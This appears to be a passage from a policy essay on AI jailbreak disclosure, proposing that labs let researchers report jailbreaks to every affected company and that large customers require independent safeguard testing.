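Some of these changes would need no new organisation or law. OpenAI and Anthropic could amend their NDAs so that researchers may report a jailbreak to every company it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend this, and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme already allows it. Large customers could ask for independent test results in their next contracts. Getting a slow company to act on a report will probably take longer, because customers or governments would have to be willing to turn down a capable model with weak safeguards.
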